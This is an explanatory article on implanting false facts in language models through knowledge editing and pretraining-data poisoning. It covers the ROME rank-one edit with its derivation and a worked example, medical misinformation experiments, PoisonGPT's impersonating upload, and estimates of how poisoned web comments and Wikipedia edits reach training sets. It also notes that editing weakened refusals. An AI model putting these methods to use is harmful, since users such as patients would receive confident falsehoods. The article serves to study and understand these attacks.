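# Attacks that implant false facts in language models

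## What it means to change what a model holds true

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask such programs factual questions, and some attacks target the answers. The attacker makes a model state a particular falsehood as fact, with the same fluency and confidence as its other statements, while leaving the rest of its behaviour almost or entirely unchanged.

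Acetaminophen, also known as paracetamol, is a common painkiller. *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, a notice from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the adult maximum as 4,000 mg a day across all medicines and warns that an overdose can cause severe liver damage and death. Even doses close to that limit can harm the liver in some people, according to Harvard Health's *Acetaminophen safety*. Now suppose that a model answers every other medical question normally but gives the maximum as 8,000 mg. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) uses this doubled dose to illustrate how a manipulated model could harm a patient. More than 600 medicines contain the drug, so someone taking two or three flu remedies has good reason to ask for the maximum, and the false answer would look like any other.

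The 8,000 mg figure is an *implanted fact*: a specific false claim that someone has deliberately caused a model to treat as true.

### How a model comes to state facts

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a long series of computations, and produces a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The computations are governed by adjustable numbers called *weights*, or parameters, and the models used in attack experiments often have billions of weights.

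Training sets a model's weights by having it predict the next token in a passage. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to raise p. Take the sentence "The maximum daily dose of acetaminophen is 4,000 mg", and treat the number as a single token. If the model gave "4,000" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.9, it is 0.11. If another document has "8,000" in that place and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 and the weights shift towards "8,000". This happens whether or not the figure is true, because the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the token in the text.

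A single document rarely changes what a model holds true. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about invented things such as a government of Mars. The probability of the new fact jumped after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. Over ten exposures, a hundred training steps apart, these small jumps accumulated. The model gained more from each exposure when the passage was repeated verbatim than when it was paraphrased, but it also lost that gain faster. With paraphrased passages, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the original ones.

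Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowledge, which a model can use in any phrasing, from the memory of one particular sentence. They trained small models on made-up biographies and held back some sentence patterns for each person. If a model gave the right birthplace in a pattern it had never seen for that person, it could not be reciting a memorized sentence. Drawing on earlier research, they also describe this knowledge as stored in certain blocks of weights that work roughly like a lookup table, with a subject's name as the key and its attributes as the entries. For example, "acetaminophen" would be a key, and the 4,000 mg limit would be one of its entries.

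An attacker can implant a false fact in two ways. *Data poisoning* means placing chosen false or harmful text in a model's training data, so that the model learns from it during ordinary training. *Knowledge editing* means changing a model's weights directly so that it gives a new answer about one fact. The degree to which an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged is called *locality*. Developers value locality because they may want to correct a single outdated fact. It also helps attackers avoid detection, because users who get correct answers about ibuprofen have less reason to suspect a false answer about acetaminophen.

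Models pass through three stages on their way to a user:

- In *pretraining* the developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Most factual knowledge enters here.
- *Post-training* is the further training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse some requests. It uses example answers and human or automated ratings. *Refusal training* is the part that teaches a model to decline certain kinds of request.
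- In *deployment* people use the finished model. The weights normally stay fixed while it answers, although a developer may later train a new version on what users wrote.

### What "belief" means here

Writers on this subject say that a model "believes" a falsehood. Here a model's *belief* is what it asserts or relies on as true across differently worded questions and tasks. This definition describes behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness. The usage is established. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) credits a system with believing a claim if it acts as if the claim were true, which in practice means that it answers paraphrased questions the same way and gets the implications right. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a similar test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes P if "it consistently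 outputs P or text strings of similar content consistent with P".

Examiners use several wordings because the answer to one *direct probe*, a question that asks directly for the fact that may have been altered, can be an accident of phrasing or of the randomness with which models pick their words. Suppose an attack tries to raise the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen that a model gives for adults from the correct 4,000 mg to 8,000 mg. An examiner would ask for the maximum dose, then how many 500 mg tablets an adult may take in a day, then whether 6,000 mg is safe, and then for a draft of a patient leaflet. A model that gave 8,000 mg by accident would contradict it in other answers, while a model with the implanted fact would allow sixteen tablets instead of the correct eight, say 6,000 mg is safe, and put the wrong limit in the leaflet.

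Models are not consistent by default, which makes the test useful. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) measured how often a model gave the same output to two paraphrases of one question, and found agreement in about 70% of pairs on one dataset and 26% on another. Agreement was much higher where the model's answer was correct. Those models are old and weak by present standards, but the pattern suggests that a wrong answer that stays the same through every rewording is worth investigating.

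More recent evidence supports using the word "belief" for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets, about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, one of them screening for kidney disease. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers they had held back. For highly capable models it could, with ranking scores between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weaker models were much less coherent. The study concerns judgements under uncertainty, not stored facts like a dose limit, so its findings apply only partly to implanted facts, but they are a reason for caution about the word "belief" where an experiment used a small model.

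Some philosophers and computer scientists reject the word "belief" for language models because, they argue, a model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means, since a program that has to predict text about the world may do so by keeping track of what is true. They would look for belief in the model's internal states, because behaviour is weak evidence, and they require a candidate state to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing answers. The behavioural definition leaves this dispute open. A patient who reads "8,000 mg" faces the same danger whatever the model's internal states are, but those states matter to anyone who wants to find or remove the falsehood.

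Extra training can damage what a model knows even when every sentence in the training text is true. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly corrupted what it had stored about the old ones. To show that the attacker's text *caused* the false belief, careful experiments therefore also include a *matched control*, a model trained in the same way on the same amount of text, with true statements in place of the false ones. If only the poisoned model gives 8,000 mg, the false statements caused the error.

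### Four things that are not implanted facts

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. The attacker types the prompt, wants the output and knows what it is, whereas with an implanted fact the person who types the question is the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies the two attacks under different aims. It calls getting round an owner's restrictions "misuse enablement", and making a system perform badly at its intended job, to the attacker's benefit, an "integrity violation".

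A *backdoor* is closer to an implanted fact, because both are stored in the model's weights. But a backdoor depends on a *trigger*, a word or phrase that must appear in the prompt before the model shows the planted behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) built three attacks of this type and a fourth, "belief manipulation", which needs no trigger and can affect any user who asks about the topic. Most implanted facts also work without a trigger, so they can reach more users than a backdoor but are easier to discover by accident.

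Ordinary *hallucination* is the confident invention of false details that nobody planted. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, as soon as models had learned facts about some individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people absent from the training data. Hallucination is therefore most likely where data are thin, as with the dose of an obscure drug. The acetaminophen limit is widely published, so if a model gets it wrong, the cause is probably something other than missing data. A single false answer is not enough to tell whether missing data or something else caused it, because the difference lies in the model's history.

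False text can also reach a model through its prompt. Many products use *retrieval*, which means they look up documents when a user asks a question and place them in the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. A false document may lead to a false answer, but deleting the document fixes the problem. Models also tend to treat text in the prompt differently from what they learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On simple questions, it acted on the fact without citing the prompt in only 9% of its responses. When it went along with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that a larger model would use a false fact from its prompt in practical tasks but often abandoned it when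 challenged.

The border can still shift. After Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about ten thousand false facts that each stated their fact at the start, the 9% rose to 86% on new facts from the same generator. Retrieval also does not protect against a falsehood in the weights. Han and colleagues warn, in a scenario they did not test, that a manipulated model could still steer its user to the wrong information, and that a busy clinician might not check the answer against the guideline.

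| | What has changed | Who gets the bad output | The acetaminophen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted fact | The weights | Anyone who asks about the subject | Every user reads 8,000 mg |
| Jailbreak | The prompt | The attacker, who wants it | Someone extracts advice on poisoning that the developer has forbidden |
| Triggered backdoor | The weights | Anyone whose prompt contains the trigger | 8,000 mg appears only next to a secret phrase |
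| Hallucination | Nothing; no attacker exists | Whoever asks where knowledge is thin | The model invents a limit for a little-known drug |
| False text in the prompt or retrieval | The documents supplied with the question | Users whose question brings up that text | The model repeats 8,000 mg from a bad web page |

### Obeying the rules and telling the truth

Developers write content policies, which state what a model should decline to produce, and train the model to comply. Truth is a separate requirement. *Are language models rational?* (2024) takes truth as the special standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective however well its holder behaves. Accurate instructions for making a poison meet this standard but violate content policies. The sentence "Adults can take up to 8,000 mg of acetaminophen a day; ask your doctor if you have liver problems" is false and could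 kill someone, but it breaks no ordinary content rule because it is polite, on topic and even cautious in tone.

Refusal training does not prevent that sentence, because the model ought to answer the question. Other parts of post-training reward responses human raters prefer, and a rater who does not know the correct dose may well prefer the confident answer.

The usual tests follow the same division. A *safety benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts that tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or avoids toxic output. A *capability benchmark*, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, is a fixed set of questions that tests general knowledge or reasoning. The acetaminophen model could do well on both, because it refuses the requests it should and a general exam is unlikely to include a question about that one dose.

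### Where an attacker can act

NIST sorts attackers by whether they control the training data, the model itself, the outside resources a model reads while answering, or only the questions put to it. To implant a fact in the weights, an attacker must control the training data or the model, and there are four main places to gain that control.

- Web text requires the least access, since anyone who can publish a page or edit a public one may see it end up in pretraining data.
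- Fine-tuning data requires a way into the smaller collections that developers use after pretraining, for instance as a contributor to a public dataset.
- User feedback requires no more than an ordinary account, provided that the developer trains on users' ratings or conversations.
- Published weights require only a download, after which the attacker alters the model, uploads the copy, and needs somebody to adopt it.

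The feasibility of an attack depends on how much text the attacker must supply, as well as how easily they can get it into the training data. This amount is usually measured by the *poison rate*, the share of training tokens (or of documents, where stated) that came from the attacker. In a pretraining set of a trillion tokens, a rate of 0.1% means a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues consider that feasible. They cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's data, so the altered text would be about 0.27% of the whole. The estimate covers how much text an attacker could alter, but not whether edits on that scale would go unnoticed.

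Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often check their post-training data by hand. Pretraining sets are too large for anyone to read in full. Problems with feedback from the public go back further. NIST's first listed real-world case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay updated itself from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

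Hospitals have privacy reasons to run open models on their own machines, but others may have altered those models before the hospital downloads them. Han and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which a group downloads a model from a shared repository, fine-tunes it, and uploads the result for others. A falsehood added at any point in that chain can be passed on with the weights, so a hospital that builds its assistant on an altered copy may adopt the false 8,000 mg limit without any contact with the attacker.

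## Experiments that edit false facts into the weights

Knowledge editing requires a copy of a model's weights but no training text, and researchers also use it to study where a model stores its facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) and warned that people could use it to add misinformation to a model. Most of the attack experiments use ROME almost unchanged, so its mechanics explain many of their results.

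### Where a model keeps a fact

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token is represented by a list of numbers, called a *vector*, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two components to that vector. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens. The *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), or feed-forward layer, works on one token at a time and contains two matrices (rectangular tables of weights). The first matrix multiplies the token's vector h, and a function σ then suppresses negative results, giving k = σ(W₁h). The second matrix multiplies k to give the MLP's output, v = W₂k.

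*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that these two steps have nearly the same form as a memory lookup. It conjectured that each row of weights in the first matrix responds to some pattern in the text, and that a matching row in the second matrix represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Meng and colleagues use a coarser version, treating the whole vector k as a key and the whole vector v as its value, so that the second matrix stores many key-value pairs. For acetaminophen, the key is k at the last token of the drug's name, and the dose limit is part of v.

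To find out which layers matter, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 prompts that it could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On average, it gave the right word a probability of 27.0%. The researchers added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which cut the average to 8.5%, and then restored the original values in one place at a time. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring middle layers at the last token of the name raised the average by 6.6 percentage points, to 15.0%. Restoring attention at the same token raised it by only 1.6 points.

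The key-value picture is still a hypothesis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as "one interpretation" of the feed-forward layer. A successful edit shows that a change at that point is enough to alter the answer, but not that the model stored the fact only there.

### The rank-one edit

An edit needs a key, a value and a change to the weights. To compute the key, Meng and colleagues run several short texts ending in the subject's name through the model and average the k vectors at the last token, so that the key does not depend on any one text.

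To find the value, they search for a vector v_adv that makes the false completion likely when it replaces the MLP's normal output at that token. The search uses the same −log p penalty as ordinary training but adjusts only this vector, not the weights. A second penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that an edit to acetaminophen's dose doesn't stop the model from describing it as a drug. Han and colleagues, who applied the method to medicine, write the value as v_adv = v + δ, where δ is the adjustment that makes the false completion most probable.

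The last step changes the second matrix, called W from here on. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys that the model already uses, and V the matrix of their values. The new matrix W* must satisfy W*k = v_adv exactly, while keeping W*K as close as possible to V, measured by squared error. The derivation assumes that the original W was already the best fit to the old pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the new requirement changes this to W*KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W* − W)C = Λkᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C, and choosing Λ so that W*k comes out as v_adv, gives the edit:

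W* − W = (v_adv − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The factor v_adv − Wk is the gap between the output the attacker wants and the current output. The factor C⁻¹k determines how strongly the edit affects every other key. Multiplying a column by a row gives a *rank-one* matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The whole edit took about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card.

C has to come from many keys, because it is the only part of the formula that contains information about the model's other facts. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors, collected from every token in a random sample of Wikipedia articles. Han and colleagues print C = kkᵀ instead. If k is a single vector with more than one entry, that matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't be computed as printed. They cite Meng and colleagues for the solution, and they probably used the usual C in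 their experiments but wrote it loosely in the article.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses keys with only two. W is the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each key's value is the key itself. The key for acetaminophen is k = (1, 0), and the attacker wants its value to be v_adv = (0, 1). C has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

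The inverse of C has the rows (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3), so C⁻¹k = (4/3, −2/3) and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 4/3. Dividing C⁻¹k by 4/3 gives (1, −0.5), which is written as a row. The gap v_adv − Wk is the column (−1, 1), and multiplying it by the row gives a change with the rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Adding this change to the identity gives W*, with the rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

| Key | Output before | Output after | Share of the edit the key receives |
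|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), acetaminophen | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.5, 1), a second drug | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1), a third drug | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |

The edit changes the output for acetaminophen as the attacker intended. The second drug keeps exactly the same value, even though its key overlaps with the edited one. The third drug's output moves halfway to a different value, despite no overlap between its key and the edited key.

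This happens because the C in the example is what a sample of exactly two keys, (0.5, 1) and about (0.87, 0), would produce. The first is the second drug's key, so the edit preserved that drug's output. The other points in the same direction as acetaminophen's key, so the edit necessarily changed its output. No key in the sample represented the third drug alone, so the formula did not penalize changing that drug's output. If C had been the identity matrix, the third drug's output would have stayed the same and the second's would have moved from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1.5).

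Locality therefore depends on which keys went into the estimate of C. A real model has far more keys than its matrix has dimensions, so no edit can leave the matrix's outputs for all of them unchanged. The formula minimises the total error over the sample, so text that is common on Wikipedia gets the most protection. Side effects are more likely for rare subjects and for subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's.

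### What a single edit changes

Meng and colleagues measured these side effects with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements chosen to be hard to implant. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The test asks whether the edited model now finds "Glasgow" more probable than "Ankara", first in the wording used for the edit and then in paraphrases. It also asks about neighbours, in this case other institutions in Ankara such as the Turkish Red Crescent, for which "Ankara" should still win. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records:

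| Method | False answer wins, original wording | False answer wins, paraphrases | True answer still wins for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Plain fine-tuning implants the false fact but also spreads it to the neighbours. If the changes to the weights are capped, most neighbours stay correct, but the model then repeats the false fact mainly in the wording it was trained on. ROME largely avoids both problems. The contrast was sharper on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Before the edit, 83.0% of the neighbours were correct, compared with 78.9% after ROME and only 10.3% after fine-tuning.

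Testing the models on neighbouring facts revealed the damage. An older test asks each edited model about a randomly chosen unrelated fact. On that test, accuracy was between 23.2% and 24.9% for every editing method, compared with 24.2% with no edit. Random questions therefore would not have distinguished edits that damaged neighbouring facts from edits that didn't.

An edit also changes statements that the attacker never wrote. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie's field was medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics, as it had before the edit. When they edited the model to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it added that Loch Lomond was nearby. Such invented details make a false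 fact more convincing because the rest of the answer agrees with it.

Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found those from ROME more consistent with the new fact than those from capped fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The researchers did not investigate numerical knowledge, so their results do not directly cover a false limit such as 8,000 mg.

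### False medical facts

In *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024, Han and colleagues reported applying the method to medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone. They used 1,025 false biomedical facts to attack four open models: GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Meditron-7B, a version of Llama-2 with extra medical training. In one example, the correct completion of "Insulin is a common medication that treats" is "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar). The attack changes it to "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar), which insulin would make worse.

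OpenAI's GPT-4o helped write the 5,125 test prompts. A doctor with 12 years' experience checked 50 entries and judged 47 consistent with the intended false statement, two almost consistent and one inconsistent. If the remaining entries were of similar quality, the faulty ones would be too few to affect the averages much.

Each attack changed the second matrix of one MLP, which holds about 1.1% of the model's weights. In GPT-J that matrix has about 66 million weights, but the change is rank-one, so one column and one row determine all of it. After the edits, the average probability of the correct completion fell and that of the false one rose greatly. The same happened when the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

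They also asked about each altered fact in other contexts and let the models write freely. After one edit implanted the false claim that nitroprusside treats high blood sugar, GPT-J repeated it in answer to several different prompts. The drug actually lowers blood pressure by widening the blood vessels. After another edit implanted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, words such as "gene", "cell" and "chemotherapy" became more common in the generated text.

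To measure the effect across all 1,025 facts, Han and colleagues used a separate language model to score how close each text was in meaning to the false statement. The scores rose after the attacks by far more than chance would explain. This is weaker evidence than the paraphrase test, since a text that rejected the false claim could also score higher. Together, the two tests suggest that the edits did more than make the models repeat one sentence. They do not show whether a model would stick to the false fact when challenged.

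The rank-one edit beat fine-tuning on all four measures that Han and colleagues used: success on the original prompt, success on paraphrases, effect on related content (*portability*) and locality. They scored the first two by the share of tokens that match the false target, so a partial match earns partial credit. Han and colleagues treat the fine-tuned models as a stand-in for data poisoning, but the two are only loosely similar. They trained a single layer directly on the false statement, whereas someone who poisons pretraining data has to get the model to learn false text alongside an enormous amount of other text.

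In a further test, Han and colleagues wrote false statements aimed at questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the US. They left out questions that required calculation, which gave them 1,048 statements. After being attacked with these statements, Llama-3-8B answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original model. Both models always chose the most probable next token, so random word choice did not cause the changes.

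That figure counts changed answers rather than lost accuracy, since a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another or, occasionally, from a wrong answer to the right one. It is also a poor measure of collateral damage, because the attackers aimed their statements at these questions. The other 64% of the answers stayed the same despite an edit meant to change them, though some of those questions may have depended on facts other than the altered one. The article does not specify whether one copy of the model carried all 1,048 edits or each edit had its own copy. This matters because many edits in one matrix could change answers for reasons unrelated to any single false fact.

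The same technique can also weaken a model's refusals. Han and colleagues edited a Llama-3 chat model to link sensitive topics with responses that begin by agreeing to help. This raised the success rate on a standard set of forbidden requests from 2% to 58%.

### Familiar and obscure falsehoods

The medical study gives little idea of which falsehoods are easiest to implant. Chen, Huang and colleagues compared two kinds in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, which was presented at the AAAI conference and published in March 2026. "Commonsense" falsehoods contradict what most people know, such as "Vaccines contain microchips". "Long-tail" falsehoods use rare technical terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", which means that bone-forming cells hinder the insulation of nerves.

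In the appendix to the earlier, longer version of their paper, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the dataset. They used jailbreaks to make ChatGPT-3.5 write false statements, then had people and stronger models select the misleading ones. This produced 868 commonsense falsehoods and 100 long-tail ones, spread evenly over chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics. The experiments used 100 of each. The researchers instructed the edited models to answer in a word or a short phrase, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer matched the false target.

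Chen and colleagues tested five models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama3-8b, two versions of Mistral-7b, Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b. All had gone through post-training that included safety training. The researchers used two methods that change the weights, ROME and fine-tuning of one layer. A third method, in-context editing, only puts the false statement in the prompt, so it doesn't implant a fact in the sense used here. It scored highest overall, which makes the study's headline results look stronger than its evidence on altered weights.

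The scores measure whether the model gives the false answer to a direct question (efficacy), to a reworded question (generalisation), and to a question that uses another name for the subject (portability). Averaged over the five models, they come out as follows:

| Method | Falsehood | Efficacy | Generalisation | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Commonsense | 73.6% | 48.6% | 50.4% |
| ROME | Long-tail | 65.2% | 47.6% | 15.6% |
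| Fine-tuning | Commonsense | 60.2% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuning | Long-tail | 50.6% | 36.6% | 31.6% |
| Text in the prompt | Commonsense | 92.2% | 76.8% | 84.8% |
| Text in the prompt | Long-tail | 88.6% | 82.8% | 53.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that commonsense falsehoods are easier to implant than long-tail ones. Their clearest case is ROME on Llama3-8b, which scored 90%, 70% and 72% on the three measures for commonsense falsehoods and 52%, 47% and 29% for long-tail ones. But when ROME was used on Alpaca-7b and Vicuna-7b, both models gave the false answer to direct questions more often for long-tail falsehoods than for commonsense ones.

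The difference in generalisation disappears after adjusting for the models' answers before any edit. Llama3-8b already gave the "false" answer to 10% of the reworded commonsense questions. One reason may be their wording. For example, the reworded question about vaccines asks what they are "claimed" to contain, and "microchips" is a truthful answer. ROME's edits raised the rate of false answers to reworded questions by an average of 41.6 points for commonsense falsehoods and 47.4 points for long-tail ones.

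Most of the remaining gap comes from portability, and the wording of the questions may also explain part of it. The test replaces "vaccines" with "immunizations", a near-perfect synonym. But it replaces "tachyons" with "hypothetical particles", which covers many other things, and "cytoplasm" with "cell gel". A model that failed to carry the falsehood over to "cell gel" may not have connected the phrase with cytoplasm.

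The two kinds of edit also differ in whether they replace something the model knew. Before the edits, Llama3-8b correctly answered that vaccines contain antigens, so the vaccine edit overwrote sound knowledge. When asked what goblet cells inhibit, it answered "Mucus", which those cells actually produce, so that edit overwrote a guess. After the vaccine edit, the model answered "Microchips, RFID, and tracking devices", adding two items that the injected sentence had not mentioned.

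These scores are lower than those Meng and colleagues obtained with the same method, at least partly because the scoring differed. Meng and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer was more probable than the true one, while Chen and colleagues required the model to write the false answer. The stricter test is closer to what a user would see. Under it, ROME edits made the model write the false answer to about half of the reworded questions on average.

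Fine-tuning sometimes outperformed rank-one editing. It beat ROME on all six scores on Alpaca-7b and on five of six on Llama3-8b, but did much worse on both Mistral models. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, fine-tuning's main weakness was that it altered neighbouring facts. Chen and colleagues did not measure this, so fine-tuning's higher scores may have come with more visible damage.

In a parallel experiment on stereotypes, using ROME to inject a single gender-biased sentence into Llama3-8b raised the average share of biased answers to other questions from 63.8% to 86.4% for gender and from 29.6% to 51.1% for race.

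### PoisonGPT and the problem of adoption

The best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT*, came before both of these studies. It was published in 2023 by Mithril Security, a company working on ways to prove where a model comes from. Two of its staff, Huynh and Hardouin, took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and used ROME to make it name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under the account name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

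In the post's hypothetical example, a school downloads the model to build a history tutor. A student who asks who first set foot on the moon is told it was Gagarin, while another question gets a correct answer. Huynh and Hardouin state that the model answers accurately on everything except the target, but their evidence is a few sample answers and a nearly unchanged score on one benchmark of toxic language. They edited the phrase "first man who landed on the moon", not Neil Armstrong's name. Because ROME works in one direction, a question about what Armstrong did would start from a different key, and they report no test of such a question.

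Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company said publicly that the model was malicious. A press report in the AI Incident Database says that the company had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the planned upload, and that the fake page warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only. Huynh called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact" because the base model was not very powerful. The company was also promoting a certificate of a model's origin, and the post ends by inviting readers to join its waiting list.

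PoisonGPT showed publicly that two people could alter a model and post it under a misleading name, but it provides no evidence that anyone was fooled into using it. Huynh and Hardouin write that a false name is easy to guard against, because it relies on a user's mistake and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to EleutherAI's real page. They describe impersonation as optional. A patient attacker could instead publish a model under a new name and make it good enough to top a public ranking, though Huynh and Hardouin did not try this.

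Every experiment in this section assumes that the attacker already has the weights. ROME must read the model's internal vectors to find the key and the value, then overwrite a matrix. An outsider can do neither to a model that a company runs on its own servers and offers only through a website, so the attack would require an insider or a theft. With open models, the obstacle is getting people to use the modified copy. Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both assume that people will download modified copies from shared repositories, but neither group measured how often people choose an unofficial copy or check where it came from.

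The size of the models also limits the findings. Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues edited only models with fewer than ten billion weights, and Han and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger ones. Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts in a model with 20 billion weights and found a similar pattern, but they reported editing scores only for models with up to six billion. *CounterMoral* (2026), which uses editing to change moral judgements, ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL, with a smaller trial on Llama-2-7b because of limited computing resources. The results bear directly on organisations such as hospitals, which might well choose a model of this size to run on their own machines. They are weaker evidence about the much larger models behind popular chatbots, whose weights an outsider could influence only through the developer's training text.

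## Experiments that poison the pretraining data

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still publish false text and wait for a developer to collect it. Testing this is expensive because researchers have to pretrain one model on poisoned text and another on clean text. The three main studies of false claims therefore used small models, the largest with seven billion weights. All three found that false text in pretraining changes what a model asserts or prefers, but their results differ on how much of the change remains after post-training.

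### How false text reaches a training set

Early research on this threat examined how attackers could alter training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can change what developers later download from it. Others include snapshots of Wikipedia, which can capture a false edit before an editor removes it. The 6.5% estimate for English Wikipedia comes from this paper.

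The Wikipedia route may matter less now. Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset from the same developer. Altering 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 0.004% of all documents in the dataset. The 4.3% and 0.067% figures may not use the same unit, but the drop is large enough to make other routes more attractive to an attacker.

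Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, looked for parts of The Pile, a widely used public training set, that an attacker could poison. In their supplement, they sort the dataset's 22 components by how well the text was checked before it was included. They class seven as vulnerable: two collections of web pages, the code-sharing site GitHub, the discussion sites Hacker News and Stack Exchange, and two sets of subtitles. The fifteen they class as stable include biomedical papers, court opinions, patents and books published before 1919. Most of The Pile's medical terms occur in the biomedical papers, but many also occur in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

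Alber and colleagues sorted these components by judgement, without tracing any false text from a web page into a dataset. They count Wikipedia as stable because its editors police it, though they concede that a well-timed edit could get through.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of that journey for comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(comment enters the dataset) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

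The first factor comes from a sample of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, of which 3.4% had comments. For the second, the researchers replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text, then ran the program that extracts plain text for Dolma 3, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The third factor is the share of those pages that passed Dolma 3's filters, which was 5.5%. Rules on features such as length and repetition let 28.8% through, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%, but the three factors multiply to 0.13%.

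Most of the failures come from the first factor, because the estimate covers random pages and most pages have no comments. On a page with comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

The 0.13% is a share of *documents*, not tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. If a typical page has 1,000 tokens, comments on 0.13% of pages would supply only about 0.0065% of the training text. Even this estimate assumes that the attacker tries to plant a comment on every page in the crawl.

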